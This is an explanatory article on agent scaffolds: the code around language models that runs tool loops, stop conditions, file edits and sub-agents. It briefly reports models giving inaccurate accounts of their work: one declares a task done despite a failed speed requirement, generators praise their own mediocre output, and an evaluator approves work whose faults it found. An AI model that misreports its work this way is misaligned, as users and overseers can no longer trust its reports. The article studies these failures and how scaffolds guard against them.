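# Agent scaffolds: how the code around a language model shapes what it does, and how much reading that code reveals

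## What an agent scaffold is

An agent scaffold, or harness, is the software around a language model that lets it act. A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (opening a file, running a command, searching the web), records what has happened and controls what is permitted. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a scaffold for Anthropic's Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex is a scaffold for OpenAI's models. Scaffolds are ordinary code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, which range from a research program of about a hundred lines to a commercial product of about a million.

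### A model that remembers nothing between calls

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of fixed numbers inside it, the weights, which training has set. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

To produce a whole reply, which counts as one call, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. A call doesn't change the weights, so the next call starts with only the same weights and whatever text the program sends. Programmers call such a function stateless. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, compared the model to a computer's processor. The model turns text into text as a processor turns bits into bits,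 and memory is a separate component in both systems.

Chat programs send the model the whole conversation at every turn, though users don't see this happen. Thomas Ptacek's *You Should Write An Agent* (2025), an essay on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io, opens with a chat program of about fifteen lines of Python. The program adds what the user types to a list, sends the entire list to OpenAI's GPT-5, adds the reply and waits for the next line. On the tenth turn, the model receives the nine earlier exchanges along with the new question and reads them all from scratch.

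To show how much depends on that list, Ptacek made a second version with two lists. One began with an instruction to be Alph, who only tells the truth, and the other with an instruction to be Ralph, who only lies. A standing instruction like this, at the start of what the model reads, is called a system prompt. On each turn the program picked one of the lists at random and sent it to the same model. Ptacek asked for two plus two and got 4, then asked whether the program was sure and got "Absolutely—it's 5."

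Products that seem to remember a user from one week to the next work the same way. Their software stores notes outside the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the software adds these notes to the model's input when they become relevant. The text a model receives in one call is its context. Each model has a maximum context length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens.

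### One run of a small agent

Ptacek then turned the chat program into an agent by giving it one tool, ping. Ping is a standard network command that sends small packets to another computer and reports how long the replies take. The tool consists of a description for the model and a Python function. The description contains the name "ping", a line on what the tool does, and one required argument, the hostname or IP address to contact. The function runs the real command with five packets and returns its output, or an error message if the attempt fails.

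The model receives the description and never touches the function. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, points out that a bare model can suggest a command in prose, but then a person has to run it and paste the result back. With a tool description in its context, the model can instead reply with a tool call, a structured piece of output that names the function and fills in the argument, and the program does the running and pasting. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) traces the wide use of this mechanism to an interface that OpenAI introduced in 2023. Ptacek's loop, in plain words, is this:

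```
add the user's question to the list
response = model(list, tool description)
while the response contains tool calls:
    run each one; add the call and its result to the list
    response = model(list, tool description)
add the response's text to the list and print it
```

Ptacek typed "describe our connectivity to google" and had the program log every tool call. The log shows three pings in order, but not whether GPT-5 requested them in one response or one at a time. If it requested them in one response, the run went as follows.

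| Step | What happens | What the list holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program adds the user's question | The question |
| 2 | The program sends the list and the tool description; GPT-5 returns tool calls for google.com, www.google.com and 8.8.8.8 | Still only the question |
| 3 | The program runs ping three times and stores each call with its result | The question, three calls and three results |
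| 4 | The program sends the longer list and the tool description; GPT-5 returns prose and no tool call | The same seven entries |
| 5 | The program leaves the loop, stores the prose and prints it | Those seven entries and the answer |

If GPT-5 had generated one ping request at a time, the program would have called the model four times instead of twice, and the list would have ended with the same eight entries. If a response opens with a record of the model's reasoning, the program stores that too. The program doesn't add the tool description to the list but sends it with the list at every call, so it still takes up room in the context window.

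Ptacek printed the full answer from an earlier run of the same question. It reported a healthy connection overall, with no lost packets and average response times of about 10 milliseconds for 8.8.8.8 (a Google server that looks up internet names), 31 for www.google.com and 36 for google.com.

The code fixes four things: ping is the only command the agent can run, each ping sends five packets, every result goes back to the model uncut, and the program stops when a response contains no tool call. GPT-5 supplied the rest, including the choice of hosts and stopping after three pings. The word "google" appears nowhere in the program, and no line lists hosts to try or sets how many. The program also doesn't mention that testing both names and a bare numerical address helps to tell a fault in name lookup from a fault in the connection. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language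 models, linked to the essay on 7 November 2025 and called this kind of loop the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the first program that beginners traditionally write.

### Model, scaffold and agent

In Ptacek's example, the model is GPT-5, and the scaffold is the code he wrote around it: the list, the tool description, the ping function and the loop. The agent is the model and scaffold together, acting in an environment, which here is the network. Changing either the model or the scaffold produces a different agent. As Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is therefore evaluating the harness and the model working together.

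Changes to the model itself fall outside the term. AISafety.info's introductory article *what is scaffolding* excludes fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training, and methods that access the network's internal activity while it runs. *AutoScaffold* (2026) uses the word in an unrelated sense, taken from education, for temporary help that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves. The model receives this help during training but not in the final test. An agent scaffold stays in place for as long as the agent runs.

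Some programs built around a language model are not agents. Millidge preferred the word "scaffolded" to "agentized" because it was broader, and one of his examples was a program that summarises a book by summarising its parts and then the summaries. Ptacek borrows Willison's test, which defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools. The fifteen-line chat program fails this test because it has no tools, while the version with a ping tool passes.

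*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test. It requires a loop, tools that let the model alter its environment, context management that depends on the content of the task, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. Ptacek's ping agent would fail this test because ping reads the state of the network without changing anything, and the program keeps everything in its context.

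That requirement on context seems too strict. The research program mini-SWE-agent, about a hundred lines long, also keeps its whole history uncut, yet Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of de Macedo's definition, count it among their eleven harnesses. Including it is reasonable because its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the systems use different models. Even de Macedo's example of an embryonic harness, a loop that re-runs a project's tests at each step and declares success only when they pass, does not select context by content. It seems better to use "scaffold" for all the software that makes the model an agent, however little of it there is, and to judge its quality separately.

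### Frameworks, evaluation harnesses and orchestrators

An agent framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library that a developer imports in order to build an agent. The scaffold is the program that then runs. Ptacek used no framework, and neither do the makers of the large products. Barbaste and colleagues examined roughly four million lines of code and found no agent runtime that imported a general-purpose framework. The distinction has become less clear during 2026, because LangChain now ships its own scaffold, Deep Agents, and makers of scaffolds have begun to publish them as libraries.

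An evaluation harness is software that tests an agent by giving it a set of tasks, recording what happens and grading the results. For the ping agent, it might start the program a hundred times on networks with various faults and score the diagnoses. Barbaste and colleagues say that an evaluation harness wraps an agent, whereas an agent harness wraps a model. De Macedo separates them by their loops. An evaluation harness goes from task to task, while an agent harness goes from step to step within a task and lets each result affect the next step. In practice the two overlap slightly, because by Anthropic's definition an evaluation harness also provides instructions and tools, which end up in the context of the model under test.

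In Hugging Face's usage, an orchestrator coordinates several agents, each of which runs its own harness. Omnigent, from the data company Databricks, directs eleven vendors' coding harnesses in this way and has no loop of its own for editing code. De Macedo instead uses the word for a fixed pipeline in which no result can change what comes next. Labels for individual products also vary. Barbaste and colleagues list CrewAI as a framework, while Rombaut (2026) classed it as a platform for orchestrating many agents and so left it out of *Inside the Scaffold*, a study of thirteen coding scaffolds.

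It is less clear whether sub-agents are part of the scaffold, because one agent loop starts a second one with its own context. Ptacek observes that this takes only another list and another call to the model. The code for it therefore belongs to the scaffold that starts the second loop.

De Macedo traces "harness" from the tack of draught horses to the test harness of software engineering, then to evaluation suites and finally to agents. The origin of "scaffold" in AI is unclear. AISafety.info points to *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), in which scaffolds supported the people writing chains of prompts. By April 2023, Millidge was applying the word to code around the model. Some writers now distinguish the two terms. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what a program assembles before the first prompt and "harness" for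 what runs afterwards. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) objects that the two do not stay separate, because the running program keeps reassembling the scaffolding.

### A notation for the loop

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop in a compact form. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, meaning everything the scaffold has on record at that point. The scaffold has a rule $c$ for building the context out of the state. The model then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that depend on that context:

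$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid c(s_t))$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the model's policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An action here is a complete response, whether prose or tool calls. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it, so the next-token function $p$ fully determines $\pi$. The scaffold carries out the action, receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment, and computes the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$.

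In the ping agent, $s_t$ is the Python list, and $c$ passes the whole list to the model along with the tool description. The action $a_t$ is a response containing one or more tool calls, $o_t$ is what ping prints, and the update appends both to the list. In larger scaffolds, $c$ selects, shortens and rearranges what is in $s_t$. The model receives only $c(s_t)$, so an error message that $c$ leaves out cannot influence the next action, even if the scaffold has saved it to disk. Because the model's response is drawn at random, the same program given the same question may ping different hosts on different runs.

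In the notation, adaptation and recovery from errors depend on both the scaffold and the model, though Zhang and colleagues argue that they are properties of the scaffold alone. Ptacek's ping function turns a failure into a line of text, and the loop passes that text to GPT-5, which could not otherwise respond to the failure. Whether GPT-5 then tries another host, gives up or reports a healthy connection anyway depends on $\pi$.

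This raises two questions about any agent. The first is how much the agent's success, cost and conduct change when the update rule, the set of permitted actions or $c$ changes but $\pi$ stays the same. The second is what a person or a program can learn about the agent by reading its scaffold. The scaffold's rules are code that anyone with access can inspect, while $\pi$ lies in the weights, which Millidge called an inscrutable black box. For example, someone who reads Ptacek's program can establish that it will never run any command except ping, but can't establish from the code that it will ping 8.8.8.8.

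## How the control loop works and when it stops

Ptacek's ping program let GPT-5 choose every step. Other scaffolds fix some or all of the order of steps in code, and the more they fix, the more of a run a reader can predict without knowing anything about the model.

### Who decides the next step

The bug-fixing system in *Agentless* (2024) is among the most fixed of these programs. It always locates the bug, then repairs it, then validates the repair. To locate the bug, the model reads an outline of the project and names suspicious files, a similarity search adds others, and further calls narrow the files down to classes, functions or lines. The model then receives that code and writes many candidate patches. Finally, the model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program ranks the patches using these tests and the project's existing ones, and submits the top patch.

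Rombaut traced this process through ten separate scripts that pass results to each other in files. Each call to the model starts without any earlier conversation. The scripts show the order of events in every run, but not which lines the model will identify as faulty. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out the drawback that the pipeline can't return to an earlier stage. If every patch fails validation, no code sends the failure back to the locating stage, so a wrong guess about the file can make the whole run fail.

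In nine of the thirteen scaffolds that Rombaut studied, the model picks each action, as in the ping agent. In a few others, the code and the model share control. AutoCodeRover's code moves the run from a search phase to a patching phase, but the model chooses its own searches during the search phase. In Aider, a terminal programming tool, the user selects the files and the model, which has no tools, writes the edits. If Aider works on the wrong file, that is the user's mistake, whereas in Codex the model has to find the file.

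### Five loop patterns

Rombaut identifies five patterns from which these scaffolds build their loops:

```
reason-and-act:        while the reply has tool calls: run them, add results, call model
generate-test-repair:  edit; while checks fail and rounds remain: send errors, edit again
plan-then-execute:     plan = model(task); carry out the plan
repeated attempts:     do the whole task n times from scratch; keep the best attempt
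tree search:           pick a promising state; try several next actions; score; repeat
```

Researchers usually call Ptacek's loop ReAct, short for reason-and-act. Seven of the thirteen scaffolds use it as their main loop, including Codex, OpenHands and Google's Gemini CLI. It lets the model choose each action based on the result of the one before, which a fixed pipeline doesn't allow.

In a generate-test-repair loop, the scaffold runs checks even if the model's output doesn't request them. After each edit, Aider can run the project's tests and a linter (a program that looks for errors in code without running it) and send any errors back to the model, up to three times by default.

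Plan-then-execute is usually a mode that the user can switch on. Barbaste and colleagues found a read-only planning mode in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. In Mistral Vibe's version, the agent can write only to the plan file, and the model must call a tool that submits the plan for review before it can edit anything else.

SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton, can attempt a task several times, with a different model each time if the user wishes, and then have a reviewer model pick the best attempt. Neither mistaken ideas nor useful discoveries carry over from one attempt to the next. Repeated attempts also make agents harder to compare. Rombaut notes that an agent that keeps the best of forty mediocre patches may outscore one that writes a single good patch.

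Tree search branches from partly finished work instead of starting again. Moatless Tools gives each state a score between −100 and 100 and passes the scores back to earlier states, so the search returns to branches that have scored well. Branching requires a way to restore the files as they were. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory, so it can restore them quickly. DARS-Agent resets its container (an isolated environment for running commands) and replays every action from the beginning, so deeper branches take longer to start.

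Eleven of the thirteen scaffolds combine patterns, while Agentless and mini-SWE-agent come closest to using only one. SWE-agent, for example, makes repeated attempts, each of which is a reason-and-act loop. Moatless Tools runs the same code for a single step inside either a plain loop or a tree search, depending on a setting. Calling a scaffold "a ReAct agent" therefore leaves out much of what its code does.

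### When the loop stops

The simplest rule is Ptacek's, which ends the run when a reply contains no tool call. Claude Code, Codex and several others use it. But a model may also leave out tool calls before the task is finished, because it has a question or has only described what it plans to do. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which qwen3.7-max was given a multi-stage research task. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had produced a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and added "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiment, and the run scored zero. In a chat, the user would have typed "continue", but an unattended run has nobody to do that.

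Some scaffolds give the model a tool to call when it finishes, which is a more explicit signal. The call doesn't guarantee that the work is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a simulated telecom support case that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called `done()` and the program stopped.

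Wang and colleagues tested how well models keep track of progress by telling them to end every message to a simulated customer with a tag naming the current stage of the task, then comparing the tags with the actual state of the environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 87% or more of the checkpoints after the task was complete, but at no more than 12% of those in the middle of it. In most of the mid-task errors, the agent named a stage it had already left, though in some it marked the task as complete. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48% of those after completion, once the researchers removed some formatting that their parser had rejected. The researchers added these tags themselves, so the error rates don't show how often agents stop at the wrong moment. But they suggest that a scaffold shouldn't rely on the model's report alone to decide when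 to stop, and that a correction designed for one model may be wrong for its successor.

If a scaffold is too slow to accept that a task is complete, the agent goes on reasoning or calling tools after it has given its final answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls this a termination miss. The user sees and pays for the redundant work.

Most scaffolds therefore add limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. The settings below come from the versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026.

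| Scaffold | Normal end | Hard limit | Response to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | No tool call | 100 turns | Aborts after five identical tool calls; after 30 turns, a model also checks for loops |
| Hermes | A text reply, unless a final check rejects it | 90 iterations, then one call for a summary | Warns the model after two identical failures |
| OpenCode | No tool call | None by default | Asks the user after three identical calls |
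| Pi | No tool call | None | None |
| Aider | No errors left to send back | Three repair rounds | The same three rounds |
| mini-SWE-agent | An exit message | Steps, cost and time | Aborts after a set number of malformed replies in a row |

If the limit is too low, the user gets half-finished edits, perhaps without an explanation, so Hermes allows one last call for a summary. With no limit, a stuck agent can repeat the same failing command, running up charges until somebody notices. Trajectory studies that Rombaut reviews found that failed runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones and often repetitive. A step limit should therefore cut off more failures than successes, though it also ends some hard tasks that would eventually have succeeded. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) arranges several tests in order: signals that take little compute, then a judgement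 of quality that takes more, and finally a limit that no setting can switch off.

Repetition is harder to judge than length, because an agent waiting for a slow job may have good reason to check its status five times. OpenCode lets the user decide whether the repetition is justified, which works only if the user is present. Hermes can halt after eight identical failures, but this is off by default, so the model only receives warnings, which it may ignore.

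A passing test is better evidence that a task is done than the model's statement that it is, if the test covers what the user asked for. Otherwise, the run can end with every test passing and the bug still there. Hermes applies a looser standard. If the agent has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works, the scaffold rejects the answer and continues the loop. OpenHands can optionally have a second model judge the finished run and either accept it or send the agent back to continue.

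Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a stricter check that an agent must pass before finishing. The agent has to cite, for every part of its answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that leads from them to the answer. Ordinary code then confirms that the results exist and concern the right subject and dates, and repeats the calculation. Liu started 66 runs from points where the work was incomplete. None ended early with an unsupported answer under this check, compared with 40 under a controller based on existing software, whose critic had some permissive shortcuts, and 18 under a language model that read the full record. However, the language model also refused to let 21 of 66 complete runs finish.

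The stricter check didn't reduce completions. Across complete and incomplete starting points, 97 of 132 runs ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 for the controller. It used about 0.9 more turns and 4,700 more tokens per run. But all the tasks were synthetic questions about data, and someone had to specify in advance which answers each task required and what would count as evidence. It is hard to see how to write such a specification for a task like "make this website look better".

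### Errors and retries

When a command fails, the scaffold can pass the error text to the model, as Ptacek's did. When the call to the model itself fails, there is no reply, so the scaffold has to handle the failure itself. OpenCode waits longer after each failed call and follows any waiting time the provider specifies. Pi retries only errors that match a list of about forty temporary faults. A scaffold without retries could lose an hour's work to a brief network failure, while one that retried every error would appear to hang if a password had expired.

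Retrying can't fix some errors, such as a context that is too long for the model's window. When that happens, OpenCode shortens the history, Pi shortens it and retries once, and mini-SWE-agent crashes.

Cut-off replies are more dangerous because they can look valid. If a model reaches its output limit halfway through writing a file with a tool call, software that repairs incomplete tool calls may turn the fragment into a well-formed request to save half the file. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi guards against this by not running any tool call from a reply that hit the limit. Without this check, the user might find a truncated file and no error message.

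### Loops that start other loops

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which runs in its own context. Five of the thirteen scaffolds Rombaut studied can start one explicitly, as can nine of the eleven in the later study by Barbaste and colleagues, counting an extension for Pi. Agents use sub-agents to do work in parallel, to apply specialised instructions or tools, and to keep the parent's context short.

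Scaffolds differ in how much a parent agent passes to its sub-agents. Codex can give a sub-agent the parent's whole history or only its last few turns. Hermes passes a goal and no history, so if the user earlier said to leave a folder alone, the sub-agent learns this only if the parent's model repeats it in the goal. The scaffold's code passes on some restrictions itself. OpenCode's sub-agents inherit the parent's prohibitions whatever the model writes, and in Hermes a sub-agent can't have a tool that its parent lacks.

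A sub-agent usually returns a summary to its parent. In the notation introduced earlier, the sub-agent's entire trajectory becomes a single observation $o_t$ for the parent. A sub-agent might read forty files, misunderstand one and report a confident conclusion. The parent receives only the conclusion, so it can't detect the misunderstanding without rereading some of the files.

Sub-agents also need stop conditions, and a limit on how deeply they can nest. Codex caps the depth and removes the tools for starting sub-agents once a run reaches the limit. Mistral Vibe allows one level of sub-agents. Gemini CLI gives each sub-agent a deadline. When time runs out, the sub-agent gets one last turn to report what it has, because otherwise the parent would receive nothing.

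### A scaffold that shrank as models improved

In March 2026, Anthropic described how it had revised a scaffold that builds whole applications over several hours. The original version used one agent to split a detailed specification into tasks and another to program them one feature at a time. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. Summarising the history didn't fix this, so the scaffold periodically cleared the whole context and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Anthropic removed the resets.

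The company also added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into the full specification that users previously had to write themselves. A generator then built the application in "sprints" of one feature each, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. If the result fell below a threshold on any of the evaluator's criteria, the sprint failed and the generator received the reasons.

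Anthropic used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. In early runs the evaluator was lenient too. It found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway. Still, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, and the grades became usable after several rounds of changes to the instructions.

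Anthropic compared this scaffold with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full scaffold produced a playable game but cost more than twenty times as much.

When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic tried to simplify the scaffold. An earlier, radical cut had failed to match the original's results and had left it unclear which parts mattered, so this time Anthropic removed one component at a time. It dropped the sprints because the new model could work coherently for over two hours without them. It moved the evaluator to the end of the build because many tasks no longer needed its help. It kept the planner because without it the generator started programming straight away and built something less ambitious. In a test build of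 a music production program, which took about four hours and $124, the evaluator still caught basic omissions. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

Anthropic concludes that every component encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. This seems right for the resets and sprints, which existed to compensate for particular weaknesses. The evidence about how much each part contributed is weak, because it comes mostly from individual runs that one engineer judged, and the model changed along with the scaffold. The conclusion also doesn't apply to components such as a spending limit, which is useful however capable the model is.

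### What a minimal scaffold leaves out

The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-agent went further in the same direction. In 2024 they put much of their effort into special tools and interfaces for the model. They say in mini-swe-agent's *Nano SWE Agent* that a year later better models had made much of this unnecessary, and they wrote the hundred-line mini-SWE-agent.

Its loop checks the limits, calls the model, runs the commands in the reply, adds the output to the history and starts again. The only tool is bash, the standard command line. Every command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one doesn't affect the next. The history is never shortened, so the saved record of a run is exactly what the model received. With Gemini 3 Pro, the scaffold solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench uses it as the common scaffold for comparing models because it adds so little of its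 own.

Codex, by contrast, has about 1.1 million lines. Much of the additional code in such products has little to do with solving the task. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that terminal, web and desktop interfaces, together with the software kits for connecting other programs, make up three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test source code. In Codex, more than a hundred thousand lines are for plugins, a voice feature and communication between its parts.

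Other additions change how the loop runs. Claude Code reads several files at once but makes edits one at a time. Pi lets the user type a correction during a run and delivers it after the current tool calls finish. OpenCode stores pending work in the message history so it can resume after a restart. Hermes has 3,200 lines of code for approving commands, while mini-SWE-agent has little beyond its limits and an optional mode that asks the user to confirm.

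Most of this code goes unused in a benchmark. SWE-bench tasks are self-contained, nobody interrupts them, and a container protects the machine if a command goes wrong. The similar scores of small and large scaffolds are therefore weak evidence of which is better for someone working on their own files. Even mini-SWE-agent has grown with use, and recent versions added the time limit and the cap on malformed replies. In earlier versions, the model could go on producing malformed replies indefinitely.

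## How tools are described to the model and carried out

Ptacek's ping tool takes one argument and changes nothing on the machines it contacts, but a tool that edits files takes several arguments, can fail in several ways and can damage the user's work. The scaffold's author chooses how the code turns the model's request into a changed file, and those choices affect what the model does next.

### One file edit from start to finish

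In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, *Text editor tool*, a user asks Claude to fix a syntax error in the Python file `primes.py`. Line 19, which starts a loop, is missing the colon at the end.

To let the model use the editor, the scaffold sends the tool's details with every call to the model, as Ptacek's program did with ping. For most tools, these details include a schema that lists the arguments, their types and which are required. The edit then goes as follows.

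| Step | In the example | Choice that affects the model's next action |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | The scaffold sends the editor's details with the user's message | Names, wording and arrangement of arguments |
| View | The model asks for `primes.py` and gets 33 numbered lines | How much of the file to return |
| Request | The model sends the path, the faulty text and the same text with a colon | The edit format |
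| Check | The scaffold parses the call and counts how often the faulty text occurs | Whether to reject an imperfect call or repair it |
| Run | The scaffold replaces the text and saves the file | Whether to check the syntax before saving |
| Report | The scaffold returns a success message or an error | What the message contains |

The faulty text the model sends must match the file exactly. The line numbers aren't part of the file, so if the model copied "19:" along with the code, the scaffold would find no match. If the text occurred three times, the recommended error message would give that number and say that more context is needed, and the model could resend the request with a neighbouring line. If the scaffold silently changed the first of the three instead, the model would carry on as if it had fixed the right one. Running the same call twice would add a second colon, because the old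 text still occurs inside the corrected line.

Before the scaffold can check the edit, some software has to recognise a tool call in the model's output and compare it with the schema. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, describe how much this step varies between systems. OpenAI's strict mode makes developers mark every argument as required, so an optional one has to accept an explicit empty value. Google's Gemini supports only part of a common schema language. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, can force some calls to fit the schema during generation, but may rely on a parser to extract others afterwards. The same attempted call can therefore run in one set-up and fail in another. Barbaste and colleagues found code in Hermes that repairs some mismatches, such as by turning the text "42" into a number when the schema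 requires one.

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, must read a file before they can change it with Claude Code's editing tool. Newer models can edit a file they haven't read if reading it wouldn't need the user's permission. Whether an edit request succeeds can therefore depend on which model sends it.

OpenCode's description of its editing tool tells the model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. The warning may still lead the model to read the file first, but it isn't reliable evidence of what the program enforces.

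### What comes back from a tool

A command can print far more text than the model can use, so scaffolds shorten the output. When a shell command succeeds, Claude Code returns up to about 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, it saves the output to a file and gives the model the file's location and a short preview, so the model can search for the rest. When a command fails, the limit is about 10,000 characters, and the model gets the beginning and end of the output but no file. If the important error is in the middle of a long build log, the model has to run the command again in a way that prints less.

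The scaffold determines which command results are marked as failures. Many programs return exit code 1 when something goes wrong, but the search program `grep` also returns it when it finds nothing. Claude Code accounts for this with `grep` and several other commands, but not with `pgrep`, which searches the list of running programs, so a `pgrep` search that correctly finds nothing is marked as a failure.

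A misleading tool message can do more damage than no message at all. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when the underlying program rejected the search pattern as invalid, even if the text was there. A model that received this message might reasonably treat an existing function as missing and write a second copy. The current version returns the actual error, so the model can correct the pattern.

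### Edit formats

An edit format is the form in which the model has to express a change. Each format has its own typical failure.

| Format | What the model writes | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line range | First line, last line and new text | An earlier edit has shifted the line numbers | SWE-agent in 2024 |
| Text replacement | Old text and new text | The old text is slightly wrong or occurs twice | Claude Code |
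| Patch | Lines to remove and add, with unchanged lines around them | The surrounding lines don't match the file | Codex |
| Whole file | The complete new file | The model alters or drops something else | One of Aider's formats |
| Shell command | An instruction for an editing program such as `sed` | Nothing matches and no error appears | mini-SWE-agent |

Whitespace causes trouble in several of these. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documents the patch format with an example that renames a function. The line to remove has spaces around its minus signs in the file but not in the sample patch, so a scaffold that required an exact match would reject the patch.

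Some scaffolds therefore accept approximate matches. OpenCode tries nine methods in turn, progressively ignoring differences in spacing, indentation and finally wording. Gemini CLI also falls back on approximate matching, and if that fails, it asks a language model to repair the request. Aider can convert indentation to relative form, so a correct block still matches when the model has indented all of it too far. These methods save the model another attempt, but they increase the chance of changing the wrong passage, especially in files with many similar blocks.

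Barbaste and colleagues suggest that stronger models make strict matching the better choice. Their evidence is that Mistral Vibe replaced its search-and-replace format between April and July 2026 with exact replacement like Claude Code's. But they also report that the old version used approximate matching only to suggest the closest passage in error messages, never to apply an edit. Mistral Vibe was therefore already strict about matching before the change, so this case offers little support for the idea.

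### The agent-computer interface

The idea that a model needs tools designed for it goes back to *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which argued that language models are a new kind of computer user, with needs different from a person's. A person can ignore most of a crowded screen, but a model has to process everything in its context, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse. The paper called the commands available to the model and the format of the replies the agent-computer interface.

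The interface ran on top of the Linux command line. It had commands to search for files and text, a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, and a command that replaced a range of lines and then displayed the result. A linter checked each edit, and the scaffold discarded any that introduced a serious error, such as a syntax mistake. If a search produced more than 50 results, the scaffold showed none and prompted the model for a more specific query.

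With GPT-4 Turbo, this agent solved 18.0% of the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite. The same model with only the shell solved 11.0%. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
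| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history kept, instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |

Removing just the editing command lowered the agent's performance to about the level of the plain shell. The one-at-a-time search, modeled on how people step through matches in a text editor, did worse than no search commands. The model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or its context window. The linter helped because one mistake tended to lead to more. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit.

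The smaller differences could be chance. Without the worked example, for instance, the agent fixed five fewer of the 300 bugs. Yang and colleagues designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo and tested these changes only with that model, so the results show what helped one model from 2024.

Since then, the same team found with mini-SWE-agent that models now use the shell well enough to do without most of the special commands. It is much less of a problem now that models list one directory after another or struggle to change several lines with `sed`, habits that SWE-agent was built to prevent. Some of the interface survives in commercial products. Claude Code still returns long files in pages. With an optional plugin, it also checks each edit for type errors, where code misuses a value, as well as the syntax errors that SWE-agent's linter caught. Unlike SWE-agent, it keeps the faulty edit and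 leaves the model to fix the errors.

### One shell tool or many typed tools

A typed tool does one kind of thing and has a schema for its arguments, whereas a shell tool accepts any command as a string of text. Among the thirteen scaffolds Rombaut studied, Aider has no tools and Moatless Tools has the most, with 37. Every scaffold that lets the model choose its own actions provides some way to read, search, edit and run code. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in a circulated copy of Claude Code's source, compared with one in mini-SWE-agent. Pi has seven tools and gives the model four of them by default.

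A single shell command can search a project, filter the results and count them, where typed tools might need three calls. Models have also been trained on a great deal of shell code. But the scaffold receives only a string, which it has to parse to determine whether the command will read a file or delete one.

When the model calls a typed tool, the scaffold can identify the requested action. Each of Claude Code's tools has its own rules for checking arguments and permissions, running alongside other tools, and displaying its work. The system prompt includes an instruction to prefer these tools to the shell, partly because they make the work easier for the user to follow.

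A list of typed tools shows a reader of the code what the agent can do only if none of the tools is a shell. Claude Code has a shell tool, so its other 42 tools affect how the model is likely to carry out a task but don't limit what it could attempt. Limits on what a command can reach have to come from elsewhere, such as approval rules and sandboxes.

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) told developers using GPT-5-Codex to provide only a terminal and `apply_patch`, its patch tool. But the later *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends a prompt with instructions to avoid raw terminal commands whenever a dedicated tool exists, and the prompt lists separate tools for reading files and listing directories. The best set of tools may therefore differ even between successive models from one company.

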